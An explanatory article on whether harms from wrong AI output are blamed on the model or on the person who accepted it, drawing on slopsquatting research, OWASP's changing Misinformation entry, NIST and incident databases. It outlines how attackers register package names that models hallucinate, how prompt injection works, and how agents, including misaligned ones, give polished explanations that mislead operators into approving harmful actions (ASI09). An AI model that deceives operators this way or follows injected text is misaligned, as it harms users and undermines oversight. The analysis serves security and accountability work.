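# Whether an AI failure is assigned to the model or to the human who trusted it

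## What is being decided when a failure is put down to the model or to the person?

Many harms from artificial intelligence occur when a system produces something wrong and a person accepts it. A programmer runs faulty code, for example, or a lawyer files a brief citing cases that don't exist. Courts, AI companies, security bodies that classify risks, and people who keep databases of AI incidents then have to record what went wrong. They often write either that the model failed or that the person trusted it too much.

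Coding assistants are a clear example. They run on large language models, which generate text from patterns in their training data, and their answers often include a command to install a package, a bundle of ready-made code downloaded from a public registry (PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript). Sometimes no package of that name exists. Anyone with an email address can upload one, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads, so an attacker can query the models, note which non-existent names keep coming up, and upload malicious code under those names. A programmer who then runs the suggested command installs and runs the attacker's code. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with coining the word "slopsquatting" for this.

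Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran nearly 40,000 programming prompts through each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, then checked the package names against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were for packages that did not exist at the time, and 104 false names came up in all five models. Attackers do not seem to be rushing to register the false names. About 1% were registered within six months, some possibly by researchers or defenders. Still, at least one of the new packages carried malware, and at least 23 names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

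Claburn (2025), writing for a technology news site, quoted a PyPI spokesperson who said that users should check before installing a package that it is well known, that its name has no typos and that someone has reviewed its contents. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents links to the same article in its entry *AI Hallucinations Exploited to Spread Malware* (2025), which attributes the harm to a malfunction of the AI system. Both descriptions fit the facts, since the spokesperson was talking about what people should do next time and the OECD entry is about what went wrong.

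### Where the vocabulary comes from

The false package name is a hallucination, meaning fabricated model output that reads as fact. NIST, the US standards body, calls this confabulation. The programmer's part is overreliance, which means accepting wrong AI output or giving an AI system a task it should not be given. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that overreliance is a behavior rather than a feeling, and that it is mostly unintentional.

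Delegation matters more now that software agents run commands by themselves. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* reports that 237 code repositories contained instructions for AI agents to install react-codeshift, a package that nobody had published. Eriksen registered the name in January 2026, before an attacker could, and then saw a few downloads each day, apparently from agents. If so, no person reviewed and approved the suggestion, and the human part of such a failure would lie in somebody's decision to let an agent install software.

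Underreliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting an output that is correct. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that a person who accepts everything from a very accurate system will do well and yet not be relying appropriately, because that person is merely complying. (Researchers have not settled on one formula for measuring it.)

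These ideas are older than language models. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley classified the ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, and abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. They warned that abuse can lead operators into misuse and disuse, so in their account overreliance can start with designers and managers rather than the operator.

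Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, begin with accidents similar to the package case. In one, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. Lee and See separate trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, so a hurried programmer can rely on a suggestion without trusting it much. Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the system can do, and overtrust as trust that exceeds the system's capabilities. Overtrust therefore depends on the machine as well as the person, and a programmer with fixed habits may be well calibrated with one model but overtrust a weaker one.

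Researchers also name two tendencies that can lead people to accept wrong AI output. Automation bias is a person's tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over their own judgement or contrary evidence. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate.

### Four questions inside "blame"

Suppose the malicious package steals customer records from the programmer's employer. Someone who asks who is to blame might want to know what caused the theft, who was at fault, who must pay, or who should change something to prevent another theft. The right answer to each question may be a different party.

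The causes are everything the theft could not have happened without, including the model's naming of a non-existent package, the attacker's upload under that name, the registry's policy of letting anyone upload, and the programmer's install command. Even identifying these causes takes evidence. Bar Lanyado, a researcher at the firm Lasso Security, noticed that models kept recommending a non-existent package called huggingface-cli and uploaded a harmless one under that name. Within about two months, Alibaba was telling readers to install it in the instructions for one of its projects, according to The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024). *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* reports more than 15,000 downloads, while Willison's account in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* gives 30,000. It is not clear how many of them resulted from a model's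 advice.

Fault means that somebody fell short of a standard they ought to have met. It belongs to people and organisations, which it helps to sort by role. The developer builds the model, the deployer offers it in a product or service, and the user acts on its output. One party can hold more than one role: in the AI Incident Database's entry on huggingface-cli, programmers who took up AI suggestions appear both as deployers and among those harmed. (Programmers often call themselves developers. In these terms the one who installs the package is a user.)

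The usual definition of overreliance requires only that the user accepted a wrong output, although the word suggests carelessness. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) describes a detector for false package names. Half of the names it flagged were already on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. A programmer who looked up such a name would have found it, and may have done everything one could reasonably ask, but would still have overrelied by the usual definition.

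Law and contract determine who pays. An employer may owe its customers compensation for a theft it did not commit, while the attacker, who is plainly at fault, cannot be made to pay. Some legal systems apply comparative fault, which divides responsibility for one harm among several parties by percentage.

Someone other than these parties may be best placed to change something. A safeguard is any measure meant to reduce harm, whether it changes the model, the surrounding system or what people do, and sometimes a bystander can most easily put one in place. When Churilov sent an earlier list of false names to PyPI's security team, the team replied that the registry's list of prohibited names and its naming rules left 41 of the Python names open to registration. Attackers already couldn't register the others, regardless of what models produced or programmers typed. Eriksen had no part in spreading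 react-codeshift but made it safe by registering the name.

A single-cause label (a category or database field that allows only one main cause per failure) doesn't show which of the four questions somebody was answering. "User error" might record a causal finding, a judgement of carelessness, or a suggestion that training is the remedy, and readers will tend to take it as all three.

### Why causation cannot settle it

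Joint harm is harm that would not have occurred without both the system's error and a person's acceptance of it. For arithmetical reasons, we cannot assign fault, financial liability and corrective work in proportion to how much of this harm the model and the person each caused.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers from a model, 10% are wrong, users accept 60% of the wrong ones, and each accepted wrong answer does one unit of harm.

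harms = answers × error rate × acceptance rate = 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.60 = 60

Either perfect answers or perfect checking would have prevented all 60 harms, so the model's errors and people's acceptance of them each account for 100%, and the shares add up to 200%.

| What changes | Error rate | Wrong answers accepted | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 60% | 60 |
| Perfect answers | 0% | none to accept | 0 |
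| Perfect checking | 10% | 0% | 0 |
| Half as many errors | 5% | 60% | 30 |
| Half as much acceptance | 10% | 30% | 30 |
| Both halved | 5% | 30% | 15 |

The same is true of smaller improvements. Halving the errors prevents 30 harms, and so does halving how often people accept them, but doing both prevents only 45, because either measure alone would have prevented some of the same harms.

Kenneth Rothman introduced the idea in epidemiology in 1976, according to *Educational note*, and similar models exist in philosophy, law and psychology. In this model, a sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions that together inevitably produce the effect, and each condition is a component cause. Rothman and Greenland (2005) illustrate this in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* with invented rates of head and neck cancer. People who both smoke and drink have 12 cases per 100,000 person-years.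 If they did not smoke they would have 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of the 12, or 75%. If they did not drink they would have 4, so alcohol accounts for 8 of the 12, or 67%. The percentages add up to more than 100% because cases that require both smoking and drinking are counted twice. Rothman and Greenland write that the sum of the shares for all component causes "has no upper limit".

Overlooking this leads people to conclude that a large share for one cause leaves little for the others. Rothman and Greenland recall scientists who rejected a high estimate for cancers from workplace exposure because they thought smoking, diet and alcohol already accounted for most cases. The same mistake is easy to make with AI. If an investigator finds that users failed to check the output in 80% of a set of incidents, the model's share could still be anything up to 100%.

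The size of a cause's share also depends on the other causes present. If people accept 60% of a model's wrong answers, correcting ten of them prevents six harms, but if people accept only 20%, it prevents two. The model's errors are a weaker cause in the second case, even though the model is the same. Rothman and Greenland give the example of yellow shanks, a trait that appears in certain fowl when they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one and calls it genetic, while a farmer who keeps only the susceptible strain and feeds some birds white corn attributes it to diet. They conclude that "there is no reasonable way to allocate a portion" of the causation to either genes or diet. Similarly, the same kind of failure could look like a model problem to a company that gives its staff several different models, and like a training problem to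 a company with one model and a very mixed staff.

People also tend to see the last factor to act as the cause. Rothman and Greenland observe that people think of the switch as the cause of a light going on because it is usually the final factor to act, and that they seldom think about the wiring once it is in place. In the package case, the programmer's command came last, as the switch does.

The choice between model and person is still not arbitrary. Someone who says that checking was the programmer's job may well be right, but that is a claim about duty and needs support from something such as what the deployer promised or what the profession expects. The law does something similar when it singles out one component as the "proximate" cause, a term that, as Rothman and Greenland note, implies a more direct connection or responsibility. Percentages under comparative fault have to add up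 to 100, so they cannot simply be the causal shares from the table.

### Acceptance depends on the model too

The share of wrong answers that users accept, 60% in the example, depends on the model as well as the users. Suppose the developer trains the model to word its doubtful answers more cautiously, without changing its accuracy, and users now accept 40% of the wrong ones. Harms fall from 60 to 40. The error rate is still 10%, so a measurement of the model's accuracy would show no improvement. A study of the users would suggest that they had become better at checking, though only the wording of the answers had changed.

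In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had 210 people judge recorded moves from a puzzle task in which an AI system picks pieces on a person's instructions. With the system's original messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong moves. The researchers then kept the moves but rewrote the messages, adding a precise description of the chosen piece and, on wrong moves, an expression of doubt. Acceptance of wrong moves fell to 36%, while people still accepted 74% of the right ones. However, the researchers already knew which moves were wrong. When they instead placed the doubt according to the model's own uncertainty, which was a weak guide to its errors, the hedges could do more harm than good. People may also behave differently in live work than when judging recordings.

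Badly aimed caution can also make users reject correct answers, which the count of harms doesn't include. In the example, 900 answers are correct. If the new wording also cuts acceptance of those from 90% to 80%, users reject 90 more correct answers while avoiding 20 harms, which may or may not be worthwhile.

The wording of current models' answers gives users little help in judging which ones are wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five models with public weights 142 factual questions and found that 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge. The models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7%) than when they were right (11.1%), but that difference is of limited use to a reader who sees one answer at a time.

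The deployer's choices matter as well. Ibrahim and colleagues sort the influences on overreliance into those of the model, the system around it and the user, and they count interface design as part of the system. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes the prompt that npm's package runner displays before it installs something new. The prompt gives the package's name and a choice to proceed, but nothing that distinguishes malware from a legitimate tool, and by Eriksen's account everyone just presses "y". An acceptance rate measured at that prompt therefore partly reflects the prompt's design.

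The person also affects the error rate. Sadi and colleagues asked each question twice, once in full and once with its main referent missing, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification, or declined to answer, about a third of the time. When they did answer, their error rate rose from 39.1% on the full questions to 52.0% on the vague ones. A user who asks carelessly can therefore raise the 10% error rate, and a developer can lower it by making the model ask for clarification more often.

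## How do security frameworks classify a wrong answer that someone acted on?

Security teams work from shared lists of the ways software goes wrong. One such list for applications built on language models is the Top 10 from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit. The list has no legal force, but Respan (2026), a company that sells AI testing, points out that auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's material as a baseline. OWASP's list can therefore affect what customers ask a software company to fix.

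Expert contributors to the list's first edition wrote up 43 threats and chose ten by vote (OWASP, 2023). Every edition since has had an entry for wrong answers that people believe. OWASP first called this entry Overreliance and now calls it Misinformation, and it has rewritten the definition with each edition.

### From "Overreliance" to "Misinformation"

A copy titled *LLM09* preserves the wording of version 1.0, from 2023. Under that wording, overreliance occurred when "systems or people depend on LLMs" (large language models) for decisions or content without sufficient oversight. On this definition, the failure is the dependence itself, and wrong answers are the reason it is dangerous. Four of the five examples, however, were things the model did, such as giving inaccurate information or suggesting insecure code. The fifth was a provider's failure to tell users about the risks.

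Version 1.1 followed in October 2023 under the same title, but OWASP now began its description with the model's error. Overreliance "can occur when an LLM produces erroneous information" and presents it authoritatively, and harm follows when people or systems trust it without confirmation. This is closer to how such harm unfolds, and it recognizes that an answer's wording affects whether people accept it. OWASP also cut the examples to two, dropping the provider who fails to warn users. In one, the overall system lacks checks and balances, so the error misleads the user. In the other, insecure code goes into a product without proper review. The summary page at the front of the same document kept the older account, describing "systems or people overly depending on LLMs".

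OWASP introduced the new title, *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, in its 2025 edition, published in November 2024. The entry defines the failure as a model producing false or misleading information that appears credible. Hallucination is a major cause, and biased training data and incomplete information also contribute. Overreliance is now "a related issue" that "exacerbates the impact of misinformation".

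"Exacerbates" is an odd word for it, since a joint harm happens only if somebody accepts the error. OWASP also narrowed what it meant by overreliance. In 2023 the term covered both people and systems, but by 2025 it covered only users who trust too much and fail to verify.

The 2025 text focuses more on the deployer. OWASP cites a customer's successful lawsuit against Air Canada over false information from its chatbot. It also describes a hypothetical company that offers a medical diagnosis chatbot without ensuring it is accurate enough. Patients are harmed, and the company loses in court. OWASP attributes this failure to the system's insufficient oversight and reliability, and notes that it required no malicious attacker.

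OWASP has covered the false package name under both titles. In the 2023 versions, a programmer, "trusting the AI", unknowingly brings a malicious package into the firm's software. OWASP concludes that people should cross-check suggestions, and doesn't mention whoever wrote the package. The 2025 version starts with attackers, who look for such names and publish malicious packages under them before the programmer relies on the suggestion. The events are the same in both accounts, but a reader would probably blame the programmer in the first and the attackers in the second.

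OWASP's 2026 edition kept the title "Misinformation" and widened the definition again, to output that is incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading and seems credible enough to influence a human decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Software can therefore again be the party that accepts the wrong answer, as in 2023. The change reflects how companies now use models, whose output can trigger a tool call, meaning a request that makes other software do something, such as issue a refund or delete a file. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes the new edition's warning that in such a chain "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action".

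Invicti, a security company, gives the example of an AI assistant that reviews code and reports faults. It invents a vulnerability and reports it as critical, and an on-call engineer spends three hours looking for a fault that isn't there. The engineer was hardly careless, since investigating critical reports is the job. *Misinformation Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide from the training company SecureFlag, describes a failure that involves no engineer. An agent gets the current state of a resource wrong, the next step in the workflow acts on that error, and the system pays an unauthorised refund or skips a safety check. If anyone overrelied on the model there, it was whoever connected its output to the refund system.

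By this point the title and the definition emphasise different things. The title names a property of the output, but Respan summarises the 2026 risk as coming less from the model being wrong than from something downstream trusting it. That is close to what OWASP meant by Overreliance in 2023.

### The neighbouring entries

In 2023, OWASP classified a wrong answer differently depending on where it went next. If a person believed the answer, the case was Overreliance. If an application passed the output to another component without checking it, the case was Insecure Output Handling. If the system had more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needed, so that an unexpected output could do damage, the case was Excessive Agency, whether the model malfunctioned because of hallucination or for another reason.

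One model error could therefore count as the user's mistake, a coding mistake, a permissions mistake, or all three. For example, each of the three entries would describe part of what happened if an agent wrongly concluded that a folder was obsolete, asked for and got approval to delete it, and then deleted it using access rights it never needed.

OWASP has also moved the same kind of case from one entry to another. It listed insecure code from an assistant as an example of Overreliance in 2023 and of Misinformation in 2025. Respan reports that in 2026 it went under Improper Output Handling. A count of incidents by entry over those years would show one problem shrinking and another growing, even if programmers kept accepting bad code at the same rate.

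The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, still uses the older name Overreliance in its guidance. It defines the problem, much as OWASP did in 2023, as people or systems treating a model's output as correct without appropriate checks. It adds that people may assume "the AI checked it" when it may not have.

### Did the safeguards change with the name?

OWASP recommended eight safeguards under the title Overreliance and eight under Misinformation, so the two lists are easy to compare. If the name of a failure decided its remedies, the first list would be mostly about people and the second mostly about models.

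| Safeguard | Overreliance (1.0 and 1.1) | Misinformation (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor outputs and compare several responses | Yes | No |
| Split complex tasks among several agents | Yes | No |
| Improve the model, for example by fine-tuning | Yes | Yes |
| Validate outputs automatically | Yes | Yes |
| Cross-check outputs against trusted sources | Yes | Yes, with trained human reviewers |
| Tell users about risks and limitations | Yes | Yes |
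| Design interfaces that encourage responsible use | Yes | Yes, stating the intended field of use |
| Set secure coding practices | Yes | Yes |
| Give the model verified information to draw on | No | Yes |
| Train users | No | Yes |

OWASP kept six of the eight safeguards and dropped two, both of which dealt with how the system produces and filters its answers. It also added two. One is a technical measure, retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers. The other is training for users on the limits of models and the need to verify their output.

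So OWASP added user training only when it changed the title to put the failure on the output instead of the person. The 2025 list also has a new line on cross-checking, in which OWASP asks for human reviewers to be trained "to avoid overreliance on AI-generated content". If anything, the list focused more on people after OWASP dropped the word Overreliance from the title. In the earlier change, from version 1.0 to 1.1, OWASP rewrote the definition but barely changed the wording of the eight safeguards.

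This is one entry in one list, and contributors may have added training for reasons unrelated to the title. Still, it shows that a classification's name is a poor guide to the remedies recommended under it. One reason for the mismatch may be that OWASP wrote the 2023 list for people who build applications. Fine-tuning the model and validating its output are jobs for developers and deployers, and an application builder can do little about users' overreliance except design around it.

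The 2026 safeguards deal more with the moment before an action. Infosecurity Magazine highlights grounding outputs in authoritative, current sources and verifying claims before acting on them. Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) adds human review before high-stakes actions. SecureFlag repeats the eight safeguards of 2025 and adds a ninth, under which the software checks a consequential tool call against the real state of the account or file, regardless of what the conversation has implied. This check works the same way whether the model made the mistake or a user misled it, so developers can build it without deciding who was at fault.

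### How incidents moved the entry up the list

Until 2026, OWASP ranked its entries by the votes of practitioners alone. For the new edition, OWASP (2026) announced that it had tested their judgement against real incidents. It gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, identified 6,639 of them (about 86%) as detailed enough to sort. The project's co-chair, Steve Wilson, told the security company ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years there had been enough data to weigh in the decision.

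The vote still counts for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. To see what that does, suppose each source scored an entry out of 100 (the numbers here are invented). An entry with 20 from the voters and 90 from the incidents would get

0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 90 = 37.5

which is well above the voters' 20 but much nearer to it than to 90. The project leaders' reasoning, as ReversingLabs reports it, was that the list is a consensus product and that one noisy year of data should not override it.

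Misinformation had the widest gap of any entry between its rank among voters, which was near the bottom, and its rank in the incident record, which was near the top. It finished seventh, up from ninth in 2025, and would presumably have placed higher if incidents had carried more weight.

Voters, by contrast, ranked prompt injection first, though on incidents alone it would have dropped out of the top ten. In this attack, somebody plants text that the model then follows as an instruction. The project leaders attribute the gap to a "defense effect", in which teams fight prompt injection hard, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if voters were overrating the risk, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

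Invicti thinks voters rated Misinformation so low because security teams still judge it by how people used models in the past, when a wrong answer stayed in a chat window. Advait Patel, an engineer who leads another OWASP project, gave ReversingLabs a similar account and added that a vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while incidents reflect what has done damage. Security specialists may also see a wrong answer with no attacker behind it as someone else's problem, in which case the low vote was partly a judgement about whose job it is.

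A weakness more relevant here is that the incident count doesn't show whether models were making more errors or people were accepting more of them. The 2026 list has no Overreliance entry, so a record of somebody acting on a hallucination probably counted towards Misinformation, whatever that person did or failed to do. A large count means that wrong answers often led to recorded harm, but a reader who sees Misinformation climb the list could easily assume that models were making more errors.

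The edition's general advice assigns the failure to neither the model nor the person. Invicti quotes it as saying, "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." Companies should instead build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model fails. Dave Hayes of the identity software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that this appeals to security teams because nobody can guarantee what a model will do, while a permission either lets it reach a database or doesn't.

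Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, agreed in principle but expected the industry to misread the advice as a call for more gates and approval steps. Maccherone argued that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because it differs from run to run, and that companies would do better to detect failures fast and correct their causes. The objection is strongest against approval steps that depend on a person, because people approve things they shouldn't.

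### When trust is the target

In December 2025, OWASP released a separate list for AI agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. According to Superblocks, this list covers models that act autonomously, while the older list covers models that are components inside an application. The ninth entry on the agentic list, ASI09, is Human-Agent Trust Exploitation. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario describe it in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* as confident, polished explanations that misled human operators into approving harmful actions. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* defines it as abusing users' trust and their bias towards authority to get unsafe approvals or sensitive information.

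The operator who presses "approve" does the same thing as an overreliant user, but ASI09 classifies the operator as the target of an attack, like someone who receives a convincing fraudulent email. Most people would blame the fraudster first, even if they thought the recipient should have been more careful.

The fraudster is harder to identify when the explanation comes from an agent. Aikido, a security company, includes both attackers and misaligned agents, which pursue something their operators did not intend. An ordinary mistake does not fit well. If an agent gives a fluent but wrong reason for deleting a file, with no attacker or hidden aim involved, nobody has exploited anything, and the case looks more like Misinformation. The operator sees the same screen either way. An investigator would need to know why the agent gave that explanation to choose between the two entries, and the approval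 record may not include that.

The evidence for ASI09 also looks thinner than the evidence for some of the other risks. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the ten risks are not theoretical, and they name a case for six of them, but not for ASI09. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09* mentions fraud involving an invoice assistant as an example from production, but PointGuard AI sells a defence against the problem, so it has a reason to present it as common.

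The first defence listed for ASI09 is explicit human confirmation, which is awkward because this attack defeats it. The other defences make confirmation more useful by giving the person something to go on besides the agent's own explanation. They include displays that make high-impact actions look different from routine ones, and checks that detect when an agent departs from its plan. When Microsoft matches its products to the agentic list, it offers controls against data leaks for ASI09. These help protect sensitive information from theft but do much less to help a person decide whether to approve an action.

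### Two risks, or one product flaw

NIST lists the error and the reliance on it as separate risks. Its Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), published in July 2024, sets out twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. One is Confabulation, NIST's term for hallucination. Another is Human-AI Configuration, which covers arrangements between people and AI systems that lead to problems such as automation bias, over-reliance and aversion to algorithms. This category therefore includes underreliance, which OWASP's entry has never covered.

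When a lawyer files invented cases, both NIST risks apply, and an organisation using the profile can record both. Each of NIST's suggested actions is also tagged with the risks it addresses, and many have more than one tag. The two risks overlap somewhat, since Confabulation is supposed to be about the model, but NIST's discussion of it includes users who believe false content because the model states it confidently. The profile also has no way to show how much each risk contributed to a particular harm. But because organisations don't have to choose between the risks, the profile avoids most of the trouble OWASP has had with its title.

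The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), run by the US nonprofit MITRE, is a catalogue of the types of flaw that lead to vulnerabilities in software and hardware. Programmers use it to label what is wrong with a product. Its entry CWE-1426, Improper Validation of Generative AI Output, was added in 2024. It applies when a product uses a generative AI component whose output nobody can directly control, and the product does not sufficiently check that this output fits its security, content or privacy policy.

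That makes the flaw the deployer's. The entry treats occasional bad output from the model as a given and has no role for a user who should have known better. For the false package name, the defect would be that the coding assistant never checked its suggestions against the registry. This label is practical because it names a part that somebody can change, but it suits some wrong answers much better than others. Software can look up whether a package exists, although that check fails once an attacker has registered the name. Plausible medical advice is harder to check, and a false statement may not break any policy that the product's makers wrote down.

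### What companies pay researchers to report

AI companies also have to classify these failures when they run bug bounties, which pay outside researchers for reporting security flaws. They need a rule for which reports qualify for payment.

When OpenAI launched its bug bounty programme in April 2023, the rules excluded the content of a model's responses unless it had a further, directly verifiable security impact on a service the programme covered. Hallucinations were among the examples of what OpenAI would not reward. Its reason was that model safety problems are not discrete bugs that can be fixed one by one, and it asked people to report them through a separate form. Under those rules, a researcher who found that a model kept recommending a non-existent package would probably have earned nothing, because the danger, though real, is to the programmer's computer and not to OpenAI's service.

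Google made a similar distinction in the criteria it published in October 2023. It excluded misleading or factually incorrect content that people generate in their own sessions, and named hallucinations explicitly. It accepted prompt injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account or assets. In October 2025 Google started a separate bounty programme for AI products. This programme also excluded content problems, and it covered what Google calls rogue actions, where an attack makes an AI product alter someone's account or data with a clear effect on security.

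Both companies sent reports of wrong answers to other channels, and neither denied that such answers do harm. A scheme could not afford to pay for every false statement by a chatbot. Even so, a wrong answer does not by itself count as a vulnerability, while an unwanted action can.

Google's 2023 wording and ASI09 could lead to different classifications of an action that the user approved. Google's wording required the injection to be invisible to the victim. If an attacker's text leads an assistant to describe a harmful action as routine, and the victim reads the description and agrees, the victim has seen part of the attack but not the part that mattered. A strict reviewer could have rejected a report of this attack because the user consented, whereas under ASI09 the same consent would be evidence that the attack had worked.

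## Whom do incident databases name as the cause?

OWASP's 2026 ranking drew partly on records of real incidents, so it matters how the people who keep such records describe causes. One of the largest collections is the AI Incident Database (AIID), a nonprofit project that went online in November 2020. Anyone can submit a news story, court filing or other public source about an AI harm, and an editor attaches it to an existing incident or writes up a new one. The two incident editors are Daniel Atherton and Sean McGregor. The database's *About* page credits Atherton with 902 new incidents and the next named contributor with 93, so one person's judgement has shaped much of the record.

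*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. A system is implicated if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it, but the system "need not be the sole or dominant cause". An entry therefore identifies the system only as one of the things the alleged harm depended on. The editors don't rule on whether the allegations are true.

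Each entry has fields for the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the alleged harmed or nearly harmed parties, and the systems involved. None of these is a finding of cause or fault. "Deployer" is much broader here than usual, covering anyone who selected, operated, authorised or intentionally used the system. Atherton and McGregor list employers, law firms, users and attackers among the typical deployers. A search of that field therefore won't separate a lawyer who believed a chatbot's invented cases from a scammer who cloned somebody's voice.

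The titles are less neutral than the fields because each title needs a subject. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents that the database added between May and July 2026. One is titled "Westlaw CoCounsel Reportedly Generated False Legal Quotations in United States v. Farris", and another "Lawyer in Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines Sanctioned Over Court-Identified ChatGPT Citation Errors". Both concern bad citations from an AI tool, but a reader skimming the list would probably blame the software for the first and the lawyer for the second.

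### The MIT "Entity" field

Other researchers have added their own classifications to the AIID's entries. One comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks that MIT researchers drew from existing literature. Its Entity field records which party "is presented as the main cause of the risk", and its Intent field records whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal. The AIID's *MIT* page shows these codes for 988 incidents.

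| Field | Code | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI | 699 | 70.7% |
| Entity | Human | 281 | 28.4% |
| Entity | Other | 8 | 0.8% |
| Intent | Unintentional | 560 | 56.7% |
| Intent | Intentional | 416 | 42.1% |
| Intent | Other | 12 | 1.2% |

The Entity label records a single cause. Human causes include choosing poor training data, designing a system maliciously and using a system improperly, so the 281 cases labelled human can include developers' mistakes and deliberate fraud as well as misplaced trust. The table's 71% and 28% therefore can't be read as the shares of model error and user error. For the false package name, the person assigning the label could choose AI because of the model, or human because of either the attacker or the programmer.

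A person may still be to blame for an incident coded as caused by AI. Of the incidents, 416 are coded as intentional but only 289 as caused by humans or other factors, so at least 127 intentional incidents must have AI as their main cause. The coding scheme allows this, and one of its examples of an intentional risk is an AI system that somebody programmed to deceive. But most people would want to know about the programmer's role.

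The total of 988 incidents is also out of date. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that its AI Incident Tracker now classifies 1,600 incidents from the database. The Initiative puts the intentional share in the tracker at about half, up from the 42% in the table, and its *AI Incident Tracker* page reports that the share attributed to humans has risen every year since 2021. The human share of the full set is therefore probably above 28%. But this is weak evidence of a rise in overreliance. The most common purpose of the AI systems in the tracker is generating deepfake videos, so the growth probably comes from people who used AI to deceive others.

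### How a language model picks the code

A language model assigns these codes after reading the raw reports on each incident, in a pipeline run by a company called Arcola AI. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of this method. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately classified 10 incidents, then settled their disagreements. The researchers compared the result with the answers of eight models. Reviewers and models had to choose one category in each classification.

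The causal codes were the easiest. Every model agreed with the reviewers' settled answers more often than the two reviewers had first agreed with each other. But that score pools 30 ratings, three for each of 10 incidents, and one of the three is whether the harm arose before or after deployment. About 97% of the 988 incidents came after deployment, so a model can get that rating right almost by default. A good pooled score could therefore hide disagreement about Entity.

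The reviewers also had to ignore anything they knew from outside the reports. Their agreement with the models therefore shows that both read the news in the same way, but it doesn't establish what caused the harm. The models also differed in consistency. When the researchers ran each model three times on the same incident, Opus 4.6 was consistent 94% of the time on average and Haiku 4.5 only 69%. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that future versions could score the relevance of every category instead of forcing a choice.

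### Where the overreliance cases go

MIT's classification by type of risk has a category called "Overreliance and unsafe use", but it can contain at most 40 of the 988 incidents, or 4%. The other 948 are in the five largest risk domains, none of which contains this category. The 40 also include any incidents involving lost autonomy, job losses, environmental damage and several other harms.

This is poor evidence that overreliance is rare. The category is defined mainly by emotional or material dependence on AI systems and inappropriate relationships with them, which fits a person attached to a chatbot better than a lawyer who didn't check a citation. The lawyer's case would fit at least as well under "False or misleading information" (105 incidents), whose definition mentions people who make decisions based on false beliefs. It could also go under "Lack of capability or robustness" (253 incidents).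 Since the classifier has to choose one category, a harm caused by both the model's error and the user's trust can be left out of the overreliance count because the model's error was easier to see.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) uses a different scheme and gives nearly the opposite impression. It attributes most of 499 publicly reported incidents to use-related issues, with the harm falling on people other than the user. Part of the contrast with MIT's 71% must come from the sample, which covers only generative AI. The rest may come from the categories, since one scheme counts a deepfake scam as a "use" problem and the other can count it as an "AI" incident.

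### Looking only for technical causes

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) records what the AI system was for, how it worked and which technical faults led to the harm. Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, designed it for experts who have to work from news reports with little detail. Annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential", attach the passage that supports it and can give several causes for one incident. For the first 41 incidents, they assigned an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident, and slightly more than half of all labels were "potential".

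GMF avoids the single-cause problem, but all its causes are technical. In its worked example, Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's Arabic "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. The failure labels are distributional bias and limited training data. Both may be right, but the arrest also required police officers to act on the translation, and GMF has no label for that.

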